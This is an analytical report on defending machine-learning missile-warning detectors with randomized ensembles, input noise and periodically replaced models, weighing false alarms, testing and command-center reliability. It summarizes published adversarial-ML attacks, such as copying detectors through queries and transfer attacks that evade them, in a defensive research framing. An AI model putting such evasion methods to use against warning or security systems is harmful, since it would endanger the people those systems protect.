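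In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag used their theory to build a better randomized ensemble. They trained each new model on attacks against the whole set, including the new model itself, and then calculated the best probability of choosing each model. With four models of one design, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.7 percent for a single model to 52.1 percent, and clean accuracy rose from 81.0 to 83.5 percent. A simpler method, which trained four robust models separately and chose among them at random, reached 51.4 percent robust accuracy. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from having several robust models, and a little more came from training them as a set.

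Averaging the outputs of four models trained by a leading ensemble method gave 52.2 percent, almost the same as the random draw's 52.1 percent. The random draw's main benefit was using only a quarter of the computing for each image. This matters on a small battery-powered device, but a warning center could probably run four detectors on every event. The 52.1 percent figure comes from the method's own developers, and even if it is right, the attacker still succeeds on nearly half of the images.

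A little evidence comes from outside image recognition. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, reported better robustness on spam and network-intrusion data after adding randomness to both the training and the use of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. That work predates the stronger tests, so it is weak support for relying on a random draw against a state adversary.

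### Adding noise to the input

A defender can also keep one detector and add new random noise to its input each time. The detector can then classify the same event differently on different runs, much as if the defender had picked at random from a very large set of similar detectors.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, proved that several common kinds of noise limit how much an attack can change a network's outputs. Two years later, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, gave a simple bound for noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A change of size *a* can raise the error rate by at most

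2Φ(*a* / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *z*. If σ is 2 and the attacker makes a change of size 1, the error rate rises by at most about 20 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, they reported a clean accuracy above 82 percent and a guaranteed robust accuracy of 45 percent against changes of size 0.5.

Randomized smoothing uses noise differently. The system makes many noisy copies of one input, runs the same detector on each copy and takes a majority vote. It can decline to answer if the vote is too close. The vote removes most of the randomness and produces a new, steadier classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the vote's result. This size is the certified radius,

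*R* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where *p*_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer and *p*_B is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With only two verdicts, the formula simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). In practice the system estimates these probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

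The earlier rule *b* + *m* ≥ 10 illustrates this. If the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each of the typical missile's scores (8, 7), about 96 percent of the noisy copies still total at least 10. Φ⁻¹(0.96) is about 1.77, so the certified radius is about 2 × 1.77 ≈ 3.5, which is also the straight-line distance from the missile to the decision boundary. The missile with both scores reduced by 2.6 has moved about 3.7, just beyond that radius, and the rule misses it.

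The formula gives the exact distance to a straight boundary. If the boundary is curved, a shift smaller than the formula's distance still can't change the vote, because no boundary with the same *p*_A lets a smaller shift change the vote than a straight one does. Engineers can therefore use the formula with a neural network whose boundary they can't draw.

The radius measures changes to a detector's readings, and a missile designer can exceed it with one modest hardware change that affects every reading. Suppose a detector uses 400 brightness readings from one launch, and a slightly dimmer engine lowers each by 0.5. The total change is 0.5 × √400, or 10, which is nearly three times a radius of 3.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The radius also depends on how engineers scale brightness against speed, which is partly arbitrary. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that real-world attacks often fall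 outside the small, regular regions that most theoretical guarantees cover.

The guarantee also covers many changes that no real missile could produce, such as a plume that brightens and dims in an arbitrary pattern between sweeps. More noise would enlarge the radius, but it would also hide real differences between missiles and harmless events. A guarantee in terms of engine output or burn time would be more useful, but engineers would need an accurate model of how those quantities affect the sensor. The existing guarantee is better suited to defending against an intruder who can make only small changes to the data before they reach the detector.

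### Attackers who keep trying

If a detector's verdict is random, an adversary can retry an input that failed and may succeed. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). If a random detector classifies an input correctly with probability *p*, it does so *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*. If *p* is 99 percent, a spoofer who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A fixed detector gives the same answer each time, so repeating a failed input is useless.

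An experiment on CIFAR-10 images compared normal randomized smoothing, which draws new noise for each decision, with a fixed version that used the same noise every time. As the attacker repeated its attempts, the normal version became less robust than the fixed one, even when each decision was a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image.

Their attacker can try often because each attempt needs few resources and carries little risk. A spoofer who has to launch a rocket has more reason to hold back, since the launch is expensive and may reveal who is responsible. An intruder who can insert false data could try more often, though officers might notice a series of strange reports. An evader gains least from repeated attempts, because a missile that is detected has already alerted the defender.

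Repeated attempts can also help an attacker learn about a detector. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes a simulation in which an attacker who accounted for the detector's randomness increased its measured success by 16.7 percent. That attacker could see the detector's outputs, but a foreign state usually can't see those of an American warning system.

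Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness protects against an attacker with full access to the model. For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more noisy copies. This suggests the protection came from combining several answers. A second defense, which adds noise and then uses a model to clean the image, had nearly identical robustness in both versions.

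Their third case, a defense called DiffPure, fits less well. It removes noise with a model similar to an image generator. Its robust accuracy was 88 percent with fresh noise each time and 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83 percent, and using three matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step, which is fair, but some variation clearly made the attack harder. Their test can't show whether a better attack would remove that advantage.

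They argue that testers should prefer fixed defenses because the results are easier to check. With a fixed detector, a tester can search systematically for small changes to an input that cause an error, and another tester can reproduce any error found. With a random one, an attack may fail only because of a lucky draw. The mistaken results for randomized pairs in 2020 support this argument, although the fault was in the attack's direction, not the number of draws.

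A defender can get the benefits of noise without a random verdict. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for turning classifiers that add noise to their inputs, including certified ones, into deterministic classifiers while keeping their performance.

Another compromise is to draw one detector in secret and keep it for days or weeks, so that a spoofer would not get a new draw with each attempt. In the five-detector example, though, all ten missiles in a raid would again evade detection together 40 percent of the time, and an adversary who learned which detector was drawn could exploit that knowledge until the defender changed it.

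## Changing the detector over time

If a defender secretly picks one detector at random and keeps it for weeks, the adversary has weeks to work out which one it is. A moving-target scheme replaces or alters the detector often enough that this knowledge is out of date before the adversary can use it. The idea comes from computer security, where a company might switch a website between two kinds of database so that an intruder who has studied one encounters the other.

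The defender builds a pool of detectors, puts one or more into service, and replaces them with new ones after a certain time or number of inputs. Replacing a detector makes some of the adversary's knowledge useless, such as a stolen copy of the old detector or a record of which inputs fooled it. But the new detector has the same task and sensors and usually learns from the same examples, so whatever the adversary knows about those is still useful.

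Changing a detector's rule can defeat an attack tailored to the old rule, but it doesn't fix any weakness that both rules share. Suppose engineers replace the invented rule *b* + *m* ≥ 10 with 2*b* + *m* ≥ 15. The new rule catches the typical missile that an adversary altered to evade the old one, but both rules miss the dim, slow missile.

### Three schemes for image recognition

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, modeled the contest as a repeated game. The defender moves first by setting the odds of using each network in a pool, then draws a network by those odds for every image. The adversary watches long enough to learn the odds and chooses the attack that does best against them. If α is the share of inputs that come from an adversary, the defender looks for the odds that maximize

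α × (accuracy on attacked images) + (1 − α) × (accuracy on ordinary images)

When α is zero, the best strategy is to use the most accurate network every time. As α rises, choosing at random among several networks becomes worthwhile.

In a test on three networks that classify handwritten digits, the best single network was wrong 88 percent of the time when the adversary attacked every image. Choosing among the networks at random with equal odds lowered the error rate to 76 percent, and using calculated odds lowered it to 70 percent. On ImageNet, choosing among six networks with calculated odds gave 42 percent accuracy under attack, compared with about 20 percent for most of the networks alone.

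Choosing among networks with equal odds can also do harm. After adversarial training, the best digit-recognition network alone was wrong on 20 percent of attacked images. Based on the published error rates, choosing with equal odds would raise that to 23 percent, while the best odds would lower it to about 16 percent. However, the researchers tried the decisive attack on only 20 images.

The gains were limited because the networks shared weaknesses. The three original digit networks had quite different designs, yet an attack built on one fooled the others on 25 to 76 percent of images. The pool of networks also never changes, so an adversary with copies of them all can study them for as long as it likes.

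*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) describes a way to replace the models over time. If a carmaker installs the same network in every car, a thief who extracts it from one car can attack them all. To prevent this, each car's computer randomly changes the factory network's weights and retrains it, repeating the process until it has 20 private networks. For road signs, this took about 45 minutes on a small onboard computer. The car can make new networks whenever its computer is idle, such as while charging overnight, and discard the oldest. All 20 networks classify each image and the majority decides, with disagreement among them treated as a sign of a possible attack.

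Song and colleagues assumed that the adversary had the factory network and its training data but not the random numbers. Every attack they built fooled the factory network, but only 7 to 17 percent fooled a newly trained one. With large enough random changes, a majority vote of 20 private networks correctly classified about 98 percent of attacked road signs and CIFAR-10 photographs.

This is a good result against someone who has stolen a model, but a missile designer would have more freedom than the attackers in this test. Song and colleagues kept the alterations too small for a person to notice, and they found that larger ones fooled a new network more often. A missile designer could use larger alterations because a missile doesn't have to look normal to a person. The test attacks also targeted only the factory network, whereas an adversary who knew the scheme could train 20 altered networks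 of its own and look for an input that fools most of them.

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a system that uses a pool of ten networks and replaces the whole pool after 1,000 inputs with a new one prepared in advance. Some of the networks are adversarially trained. A filter sends unusual-looking inputs to those networks and the rest to the others, and the most confident network in the chosen group gives the answer.

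How soon a pool can expire depends on how quickly the defender can build another. If a new pool takes time *T*ₙ to build, answering one input takes *T*_q, and *K* pools are waiting, then the budget of inputs, *Q*, has to satisfy

*K* × *Q* × *T*_q > *T*ₙ

or the system may run out of pools. With two pools waiting, 1,000 seconds to build another and a tenth of a second per input, *Q* must be more than 5,000. Computing time would hardly constrain a warning center. At the invented rate of 2,500 harmless events a year, a budget of 1,000 would last almost five months.

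Amich and colleagues reported that their system resisted attacks on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs better than a single adversarially trained network. In three of the four attacks, however, the adversary had full access to the original network from which they derived the pool, but not to the pool itself. Only the fourth attack queried the running system.

### Copying a detector that keeps switching

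A malware detector can use a processor's counts of what a program does, such as how often it uses each type of instruction. Researchers disagree about whether these counts reliably separate malware from ordinary programs, but these detectors are still useful for testing whether detectors can be copied. In *RHMD*, Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues (2017) copied them by submitting programs and recording the verdicts.

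Fixed detectors were easy to copy. A neural network trained on a simple detector's recorded verdicts agreed with that detector more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers could then hide most malware from the detector by inserting one harmless instruction before each branch in the malware, which made the malware run about 10 percent slower.

Retraining the detector helped only briefly. Each new version caught the malware built against its predecessor, but the researchers copied the new version and evaded it too. After seven rounds, the detector could no longer learn to separate malware from normal programs. This result is discouraging for a defender who plans to use a series of fixed detectors, although the attack requires an adversary who can query each one.

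Khasawneh and colleagues then built six detectors, using three kinds of measurement over two lengths of time, and switched among them at random. An attacker's copy was now wrong about 25 percent of the time.

Learning theory explains why an attacker can copy a fixed detector. A class of rules is efficiently learnable if, for any small ε and δ, labeled examples can be used to find a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples and the computing time must grow no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε and 1/δ. If the attacker guesses an efficiently learnable class that contains the detector, the best rule in the class has zero error as a copy, so the attacker can make its own copy as accurate as it likes.

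If a defender switches between detectors, an attacker's fixed copy cannot match every verdict. Suppose the defender uses two detectors equally often, and they disagree on a share Δ of inputs. On those inputs, any fixed copy is wrong half the time, so its overall error is at least Δ/2, however many verdicts the attacker collects.

According to Khasawneh and colleagues, the best copy's error is also limited to at most twice that of the least accurate detector. This is a problem for a warning system, because detectors that are nearly always right must nearly always agree. If every detector in the pool errs on at most 1 percent of inputs, an attacker with enough verdicts can copy the whole system with an error of about 2 percent or less. They therefore recommend a pool of simple, less accurate detectors that often disagree, with verdicts averaged over time to recover some accuracy, but a warning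 center has only a few minutes of infrared data to average. These error rates describe ordinary inputs, though, so accurate detectors might still disagree a good deal on the unusual inputs an adversary would choose.

An evader may need only one input that every detector in the pool classifies as harmless, rather than an accurate copy, even if the detectors disagree about other inputs. Khasawneh and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the individual detectors can evade them one by one, though this slows the malware. They left this attacker out of their threat model but suggested a possible remedy, which is to draw the active pool at random from a much larger set and change it over time.

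### Identifying and defeating the schemes

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compares four moving-target schemes on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. The schemes were one by Sengupta and colleagues, one by Song and colleagues, the original version of Morphence, and Rashid and Such's own StratDef, which draws on several different types of model. The attackers did not know at first that they faced a moving target.

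In one attack, the attacker recorded a defense's verdicts on up to about 1,500 programs, used them to train four stand-in models of different types, and then submitted only altered malware that fooled at least three of the four. The attack's highest success rate was 96 percent on each Android collection and 42 percent on the Windows collection, where attackers could add features to a program but not remove any. A missile designer also works under tight constraints, so the Windows figure may be the better guide.

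Another attack, which used no stand-ins, copied features from harmless programs into the malware until the verdict changed. Averaged over all the defenses tested, including some that never change, it succeeded 69 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the collection. Most defenses failed within 100 to 150 queries. The constraints on Windows programs gave much less protection.

The attackers could also learn how the schemes changed by submitting the same programs repeatedly. After 100 submissions, they found that two of the four schemes hardly changed. Sengupta and colleagues' game calculation had settled on a single model, and Song and colleagues' system makes new models only when idle. Against Morphence, the attackers submitted one program up to 10,000 times. The verdict differed between about 3,000 and 5,000 submissions and again between 7,000 and 8,000, which suggested a budget of 1,000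 or less. An attacker who knows the budget can finish the attack before the pool expires.

Attacks on Morphence could succeed even when attackers exceeded the query budget, so that their substitute models had learned from more than one pool of models. This is fairly direct evidence that what an attacker learns can remain useful after the models change.

StratDef did best against stand-in attacks, which evaded it less than 1 percent of the time on the newer Android collection. Inputs that evaded it often failed when the attacker tried them again. But these results come from its developers' own comparison, and StratDef still did badly against attackers who knew its training data and could query it. Rashid and Such recommend using more diverse models and changing them at times that don't depend on what users submit. Replacing a warning detector after a set number of launches would go against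 the second recommendation, because an adversary could trigger the change by launching more rockets.

There seems to be no independent re-test of these four schemes from 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 comparison is still the broadest evidence on them.

### What each change costs

If changes were free, a defender could replace the detector before every event. Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2023), in *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs*, added the cost of changing to a game about web applications. In each round the defender deploys one configuration, *d*ₜ, and an attacker who has seen all the earlier ones tries to exploit it. The result, *r*ₜ, runs from −1 for the worst damage to 0 for none. If *s* is the cost of moving from the previous configuration to the current one, the defender wants to maximize

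Σ (*r*ₜ − *s*(*d*ₜ₋₁, *d*ₜ))

Changing a system's configuration is worthwhile only if the damage prevented outweighs the effort required. In web applications, switching between similar configurations takes less work because fewer components have to change. Defenders therefore have a reason to prefer small changes, but these probably also leave most of the adversary's knowledge intact.

Without switching costs, known learning methods guarantee that a defender will do nearly as well, on average over many rounds, as if it had used the single best configuration throughout. No method can guarantee this when there are switching costs and the attacker adapts to earlier moves. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore had to evaluate their methods by testing them on data about known software vulnerabilities.

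A simpler, invented model shows how cost limits the rate of change. Suppose each change costs *c*. Just after a change, the expected daily loss from attacks is *k*, and it grows by *g* each day as the adversary learns. If the defender changes the detector every *T* days, the average daily cost is

*k* + *gT*/2 + *c*/*T*

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*g*). With *c* = 50 and *g* = 0.01, the best interval is 100 days. If each change costs four times as much, the best interval doubles. The constant *k* represents knowledge that survives every change, such as a gap in the shared training data, and changing the detector more often does nothing to reduce it.

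For a warning detector, the cost of a change, *c*, would be large because each change would require recertification, and *g* might be very small if the adversary rarely learns a verdict. If *g* were 100 times smaller than in the example, the best interval between changes would be ten times longer, or almost three years, and the larger *c* would lengthen it further.

### Settings saved for wartime

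Armed forces already use a slower version of the same idea, called wartime reserve modes. The US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms defines these as characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, weapons and other systems that will help in battle if opposing commanders don't know or understand them beforehand. Forces seldom use them before a war or emergency, because an enemy who knew about them could exploit or neutralize them. For example, a radar crew might avoid transmitting certain frequencies or pulse patterns in peacetime because anyone with a suitable receiver could record them.

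A setting that crews rarely use gets little testing against real weather, interference and nearby equipment. Its faults are more likely to appear when the crew first depends on it, and the crew will have had less practice at telling a fault from enemy action. In a warning center, the first prolonged use would probably come during a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

Reserve modes are also poorly suited to strategic warning because the attack the system has to detect may be the start of the war. Officers would have to switch modes beforehand, based on intelligence that an attack was likely. In a surprise attack, the system would still be using its peacetime settings, which the adversary would have had years to study. The adversary would also see a change in radar transmissions and might take it as preparation for war.

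Software avoids some of these problems because a detection algorithm, unlike a radar, transmits nothing. Engineers could run a reserve detector on live satellite data for years and keep its outputs secret. They would see how it responds to sunlight, fires and foreign missile tests, and an adversary could learn about it only through theft or a leak. But they would not have seen how it responds to a large attack or a deliberate deception, and officers might not know which detector to believe if it contradicted the one they were used to.

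### Few observations and one attempt

Most tests of moving-target schemes involve an adversary who submits many inputs, sees the detector's verdict on each and adjusts the next ones. But a foreign state seldom learns a warning detector's verdicts. Even if it launched ten missiles a year and learned every verdict, it would need ten to fifteen years to make the 100 to 150 queries that were enough to defeat most defenses in the malware comparison.

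A query budget would therefore add little to the protection secrecy already provides. Khasawneh and colleagues note that reverse-engineering a detector without querying it is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. But transfer attacks built on a stand-in detector need no queries, and changing the real detector gives little protection against them if every replacement learns from the same simulated attacks.

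Replacement looks more useful against theft. The closest experiment to this case is by Song and colleagues, whose adversary has a stolen model and makes no queries. Suppose a state steals a warning detector and designs a missile that the detector reliably misses, but the defender replaces the detector before the attack. If the design transferred as often as the experiment's barely visible alterations to CIFAR-10 photographs did, it would have a 17 percent chance of evading the new detector. Missiles of that design would probably all evade it or all be detected, and the state couldn't find out which without a test launch and a leak of the detector's verdict. A government planning a first strike might find that uncertainty unacceptable. But larger alterations transferred more often in the experiment, so the rate for missiles could be much higher.

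How often the defender should change the detector also depends on how long the adversary needs to exploit a stolen one. A new rocket engine takes years to design and test, so replacing the detector every year or two might make that work obsolete. A new flight path takes less time, and an intruder who alters data on their way to the detector might adapt within hours. A spy with lasting access could steal each replacement as it arrived. The defender should also change the detector on irregular, secret dates, because an adversary who knows the schedule can plan to steal a new detector and attack before the next change.

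Changing the detector after the missiles are launched has little value, because the adversary has already chosen the engines and flight paths, and the warning teams have only minutes to make an assessment. A detector installed shortly before the launch may also be less reliable than the one the adversary had studied.

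## Costs in false alarms, testing and complexity

The drawbacks of an ensemble or a randomized detector would affect a warning center every day, even if no adversary ever tried to deceive it. Almost everything the center's sensors pick up is harmless or routine, so a defense that slightly raises the error rate on ordinary events could cause more trouble than it prevents.

### False alarms from votes and draws

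Suppose each of five detectors mistakes a harmless event for an attack with probability 0.01 and misses a real attack with probability 0.05. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one raises a false alarm on a harmless event is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049. The probability that a majority, three or more, do so is about 10 × 0.01³, or 0.00001. A detector chosen at random has the average false-alarm rate, 0.01. The table assumes 2,500 harmless events a year.

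| What counts as an attack | False alarms per harmless event | False alarms a year | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report from any of the five | 0.049 | 123 | 0.0000003 |
| Reports from at least three | 0.00001 | 0.025 | 0.0012 |
| A report from one drawn at random | 0.01 | 25 | 0.05 |

On ordinary events, choosing one of the five detectors at random is no more accurate than always using the same one. A majority vote of all five produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed missiles, so a defender who has already paid for five detectors loses accuracy by consulting only one.

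However, the majority vote's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the detectors making independent errors. Suppose one harmless event in a thousand, perhaps a kind of glint missing from the detectors' shared training data, fools all five, while each detector's overall false-alarm rate stays at 0.01. The majority is then wrong about 0.001 of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as before, and a false alarm comes about every five months. This corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between any two detectors' errors. The random draw's false-alarm rate doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on whether the detectors make the same mistakes.

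A weak detector does raise the random draw's false-alarm rate. A defender may still include one because it differs from the others, as Khasawneh and colleagues recommended for malware detection. If one of the five has a false-alarm rate of 0.06 and the others stay at 0.01, the average doubles to 0.02, or 50 false alarms a year. Drawing the weak detector only one time in twenty would hold the average to 0.0125, but an adversary who can fool the other four would then succeed 95 percent of the time. The weak detector does less harm in a majority vote, because its false alarm counts only if at least two others also raise one. The vote's false-alarm rate rises from about one event in 100,000 to one in 25,000.

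There seems to be no recent public count of the missile events the American system watches each day. The closest substitute is Marsh's count of NORAD's routine display conferences, which works out to about seven a day. That is close to the example's 2,500 a year but a rough guide at best, because the figures are more than forty years old and leave out events that never reached a conference.

The number today may well be higher. Hays lists repeated Israeli intercepts of Houthi missiles in space and large conventional exchanges between India and Pakistan among the challenges that the 1960s-era command system was never designed to handle. With ten times as many harmless events, the random draw in the example would produce 250 false alarms a year. Officers would dismiss nearly all of them before they reached a senior commander, but a crew that dismisses a false alarm every day or two may come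 to expect the next alarm to be false too.

### A new draw at every scan

These rates assume one draw per event. A new draw at every scan would raise them, since the older infrared satellites scanned each hot spot six times a minute. If two of the five detectors would always call a certain harmless event an attack, the probability of at least one false alarm in that minute is

1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95

With a single draw for the whole minute, it would be 0.4. A majority vote would never raise the alarm.

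Most harmless events that fool any of the detectors fool only one, so the average effect is smaller. Picking one of the five detectors at random for each scan raises the false-alarm rate over all harmless events from 0.01 to about 0.036 after six scans and 0.048 after twenty. The twenty-scan rate is almost as high as when any of the five detectors can raise the alarm.

Requiring at least four of the six scans to indicate an attack would lower the chance of a false alarm to 18 percent for the event that two detectors misclassify as an attack. But a real attack that three of the five detectors recognize would meet this requirement only 54 percent of the time, whereas a majority vote would detect it on the first scan.

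Redrawing also makes the display show conflicting verdicts for the same event. For the event that fools two detectors, there is a 95 percent chance that the verdict would change at least once during the minute. Under Instruction 534-16, the 2011 manual on missile warning, a theater warning unit can shut off its own reporting if a system fault keeps producing false reports, according to Hayes, until someone corrects the problem. A crew with rules like these could easily mistake a randomized detector for a broken one.

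### Repeating a test and tracing a fault

An engineer can replay a recorded launch through a fixed detector once and know how it will always classify that recording. If the system picks at random from five known detectors, the engineer can run the recording through all five, which takes five times as much work but still gives an exact result.

A detector that uses fresh random noise is harder to test because there is no short list of detectors to go through. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses a particular launch less than 1 percent of the time, an engineer needs 299 runs in a row without a miss. Showing that it misses less than 0.1 percent of the time takes almost 3,000. Computers can replay recordings quickly, so even that many runs may be practical. But launching a target missile to check the whole system tests only a few random draws at most. This adds to Lucas and colleagues'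 case for fixed defenses.

Testing also multiplies when one detector's output feeds into other software. Five infrared detectors and five radar detectors make 25 possible pairs, and the software that compares their reports has to work with every pair. Replacing one infrared detector means retesting five pairs.

Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, doubts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that any test could cover the larger system. He writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems within it. He considers exercises crucial but insufficient. These limits apply to fixed detectors too, but exercises with a fixed detector at least familiarize crews with the one they will use.

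After a false alarm, investigators usually try to reproduce the fault. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure of 1979, even though the system had no deliberate randomness. With a randomized detector, investigators would also need to know which detector was in use and which random numbers it received. Engineers could log both to make the detector's output reproducible on recorded data. But a stolen log would reveal which detectors were in the pool and how often the system used each. If the random-number generator was poor, the log might also help a spy predict the system's next random choice.

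Frequent retraining can also make errors harder to trace. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, warn that isolating an error in an AI system may be difficult or impossible. In a tabletop exercise about AI in nuclear command, described in their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, some players suggested responding to a suspected breach by working back to the last trusted dataset, but questioned whether this was technically feasible. If a defender has replaced its detector every few months, investigators may have to check the training data for a dozen detectors to find when the corruption began.

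### Configuration control

American missile-warning rules are meant to prevent uncontrolled changes. Instruction 534-16 makes the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office responsible for ensuring that the president and other leaders receive warning data as official standards require. The office does this through "strict control" of the system's architecture and operating procedures, partly by using configuration control boards, which review proposed changes. Strategic Command also certifies the infrared satellites' data for strategic and theater warning.

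The instruction calls for strategic warning that is timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous". Choosing a detector at random may meet that standard, since the chosen detector gives a definite verdict, but officers who know that another draw might have reversed the verdict could reasonably call it ambiguous. A three-to-two vote is also ambiguous, but it at least shows officers how close the decision was.

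A control board could approve a pool of detectors and the odds of drawing each one, so that every draw stayed within the approved configuration. Regular retraining would be much harder to approve. Reviewing each retrained detector would slow the changes meant to keep the adversary's knowledge out of date, while approving only the training process would require the board to trust detectors that none of its members had examined.

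Backup sites complicate randomization. Hayes writes that two fixed ground sites for the infrared satellites commonly run at the same time during scheduled transfers. Both can release data, though only one is the prime site. If each site drew its detector independently, the two sites would disagree 48 percent of the time about an event that two of the five detectors call an attack. The sites could share one draw, but then a failed or stolen source of random numbers would affect both.

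### When extra safeguards cause failures

Adding detectors can make a system less reliable even if each one is accurate. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this about safeguards in general in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and close calls with American nuclear weapons. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that serious accidents were inevitable in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to correct a mistake.

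Sagan argues in part that a backup may share a weakness with the part it protects, or may damage that part. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure broke loose and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

A simple model shows how this could limit the value of extra detectors. Suppose that *n* detectors each miss an attack with probability 0.05, independently, and that a report from any of them is enough. Suppose also that each has a 0.001 chance of crashing the computer they all share. The probability of no warning is then about

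0.05ⁿ + 0.001*n*

In this example, the system's probability of failure falls from 0.051 with one detector to 0.0045 with two and 0.0031 with three, then rises to 0.004 with four and 0.005 with five. Five detectors are worse than two because the benefit of each additional detector shrinks quickly, while each adds the same risk to the shared computer. Running each detector on its own computer would remove most of the problem but add more links between computers.

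Sagan also argued that extra safeguards create unforeseen interactions. On October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a New Jersey radar site reported a missile heading from Cuba toward Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the two harmless events together looked like an attack.

His remaining concern was complacency, because people tend to relax if they believe that someone or something else will catch a mistake. An officer with five detectors might examine each verdict less carefully than an officer with one, and a commander who trusts the vote might accept a shorter deadline for checking it. Hays writes that layered fail-safes, authentication steps and automated signals in command centers can increase the risk of a mistaken or unauthorized launch under the stress of a crisis. He cites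 a 2015 study for this but does not describe a case of it happening.

Sagan was arguing against high-reliability theory, which Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley developed by studying organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organizations constantly do dangerous work but have few serious accidents. The Berkeley group held that redundancy works when leaders put safety first, crews train continually and people report their mistakes. Much of the redundancy they observed was people actively checking one another's work, which is less prone to complacency than an unmonitored spare machine. La Porte replied to Sagan that the group had described how some organizations achieve unusual reliability, and had not claimed that good management could rule out accidents.

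The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit both views. Shared equipment spread errors to several command posts, as Sagan would expect, and officers caught them by checking with others, as the Berkeley researchers would expect. But frequent changes to a detector weaken the case for optimism, because each new detector makes some of the warning crews' experience obsolete. A carrier crew learns from thousands of landings with familiar equipment. Warning crews get similar practice from routine launches, but none from a large nuclear attack.

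### How people treat a machine's advice

Someone has to decide what to do when detectors disagree. Instruction 534-16 mentions staff called "walkers", and Hayes thinks they are probably officers who go from console to console during an event to collect and reconcile information. An ensemble that displayed five separate results would give them more to reconcile in the same few minutes.

An exercise by Wehsener and colleagues provides some evidence about how advisers treat machine-made advice. Players acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. In successive rounds, they dealt with AI that fused data, supported decisions and helped choose targets, and with attacks on the decision-support system. They had more confidence in human sources than in machines. Policymakers tended to distrust systems that were hard to understand, whether or not those systems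 were technically realistic. They would probably distrust a randomized detector too, because it would be hard to explain to a president why a warning depended on a randomly chosen model.

Although the players distrusted the systems, they were willing to leave them running during the crisis to collect data on the systems' performance. Some who accepted this testing were still uncomfortable using the results. Players worried most about corrupted data when policymakers relied on a single system that fused several data streams. This is a reason to show officers separate outputs, even though they are harder to reconcile.

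The exercise has serious limits as evidence about warning crews. It did not measure how much more the players trusted people, a gap that Wehsener and colleagues suggest studying. AI researchers took part throughout and asked many of the technical questions. Wehsener's team acknowledges that decision-makers without that background would probably have produced very different results. The players were also advisers discussing a fictional crisis, not officers with a few minutes to assess a launch.

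Shanahan expects the opposite error in a real crisis. He warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, and thinks time pressure, ambiguity and stress make it worse. The players raised the same concern, and some also cautioned that people overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. Officers in the same warning center might make both errors, distrusting an unfamiliar detector on ordinary days and then accepting its output in a crisis because they had no time to question it.

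Shanahan also writes that "ensembles of advanced AI models" may produce opaque and surprising results. He means many models interacting across connected systems, where one model's error becomes another's input, rather than several detectors voting on the same event. The warning still applies if the detectors' votes feed into other models. A three-to-two vote for attack might reach the next program as a plain report of attack, with no indication that the vote was close.

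### Evidence from missile-warning software

No public program has combined randomized or regularly replaced detectors for missile warning, so nobody knows what one would cost. The Space Development Agency's new low-orbit satellites are the nearest comparison, because engineers have to make software from several companies work together. GAO's January report on those satellites put planned spending at nearly $35 billion through fiscal 2029.

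Each of the five satellite contracts for Tranche 1, the first operational batch, came with a separate ground system. General Dynamics has to connect all five to one central system. It defined the common interfaces, but the companies' versions didn't fit together. General Dynamics had also planned to reuse existing software, but that software was too outdated to meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. Its estimate for the extra software work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million.

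That increase is tiny compared with the whole program, but the delays did more damage. The ground systems arrived late, which left less time to test them together. Testing was still incomplete when the first Tranche 1 satellites launched in September 2025, and the agency accepted the risk of finding some defects in orbit. This went against the advice of Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force's head of space acquisition, who said in 2022 that ground systems should be ready no later than the satellites, according to Hays.

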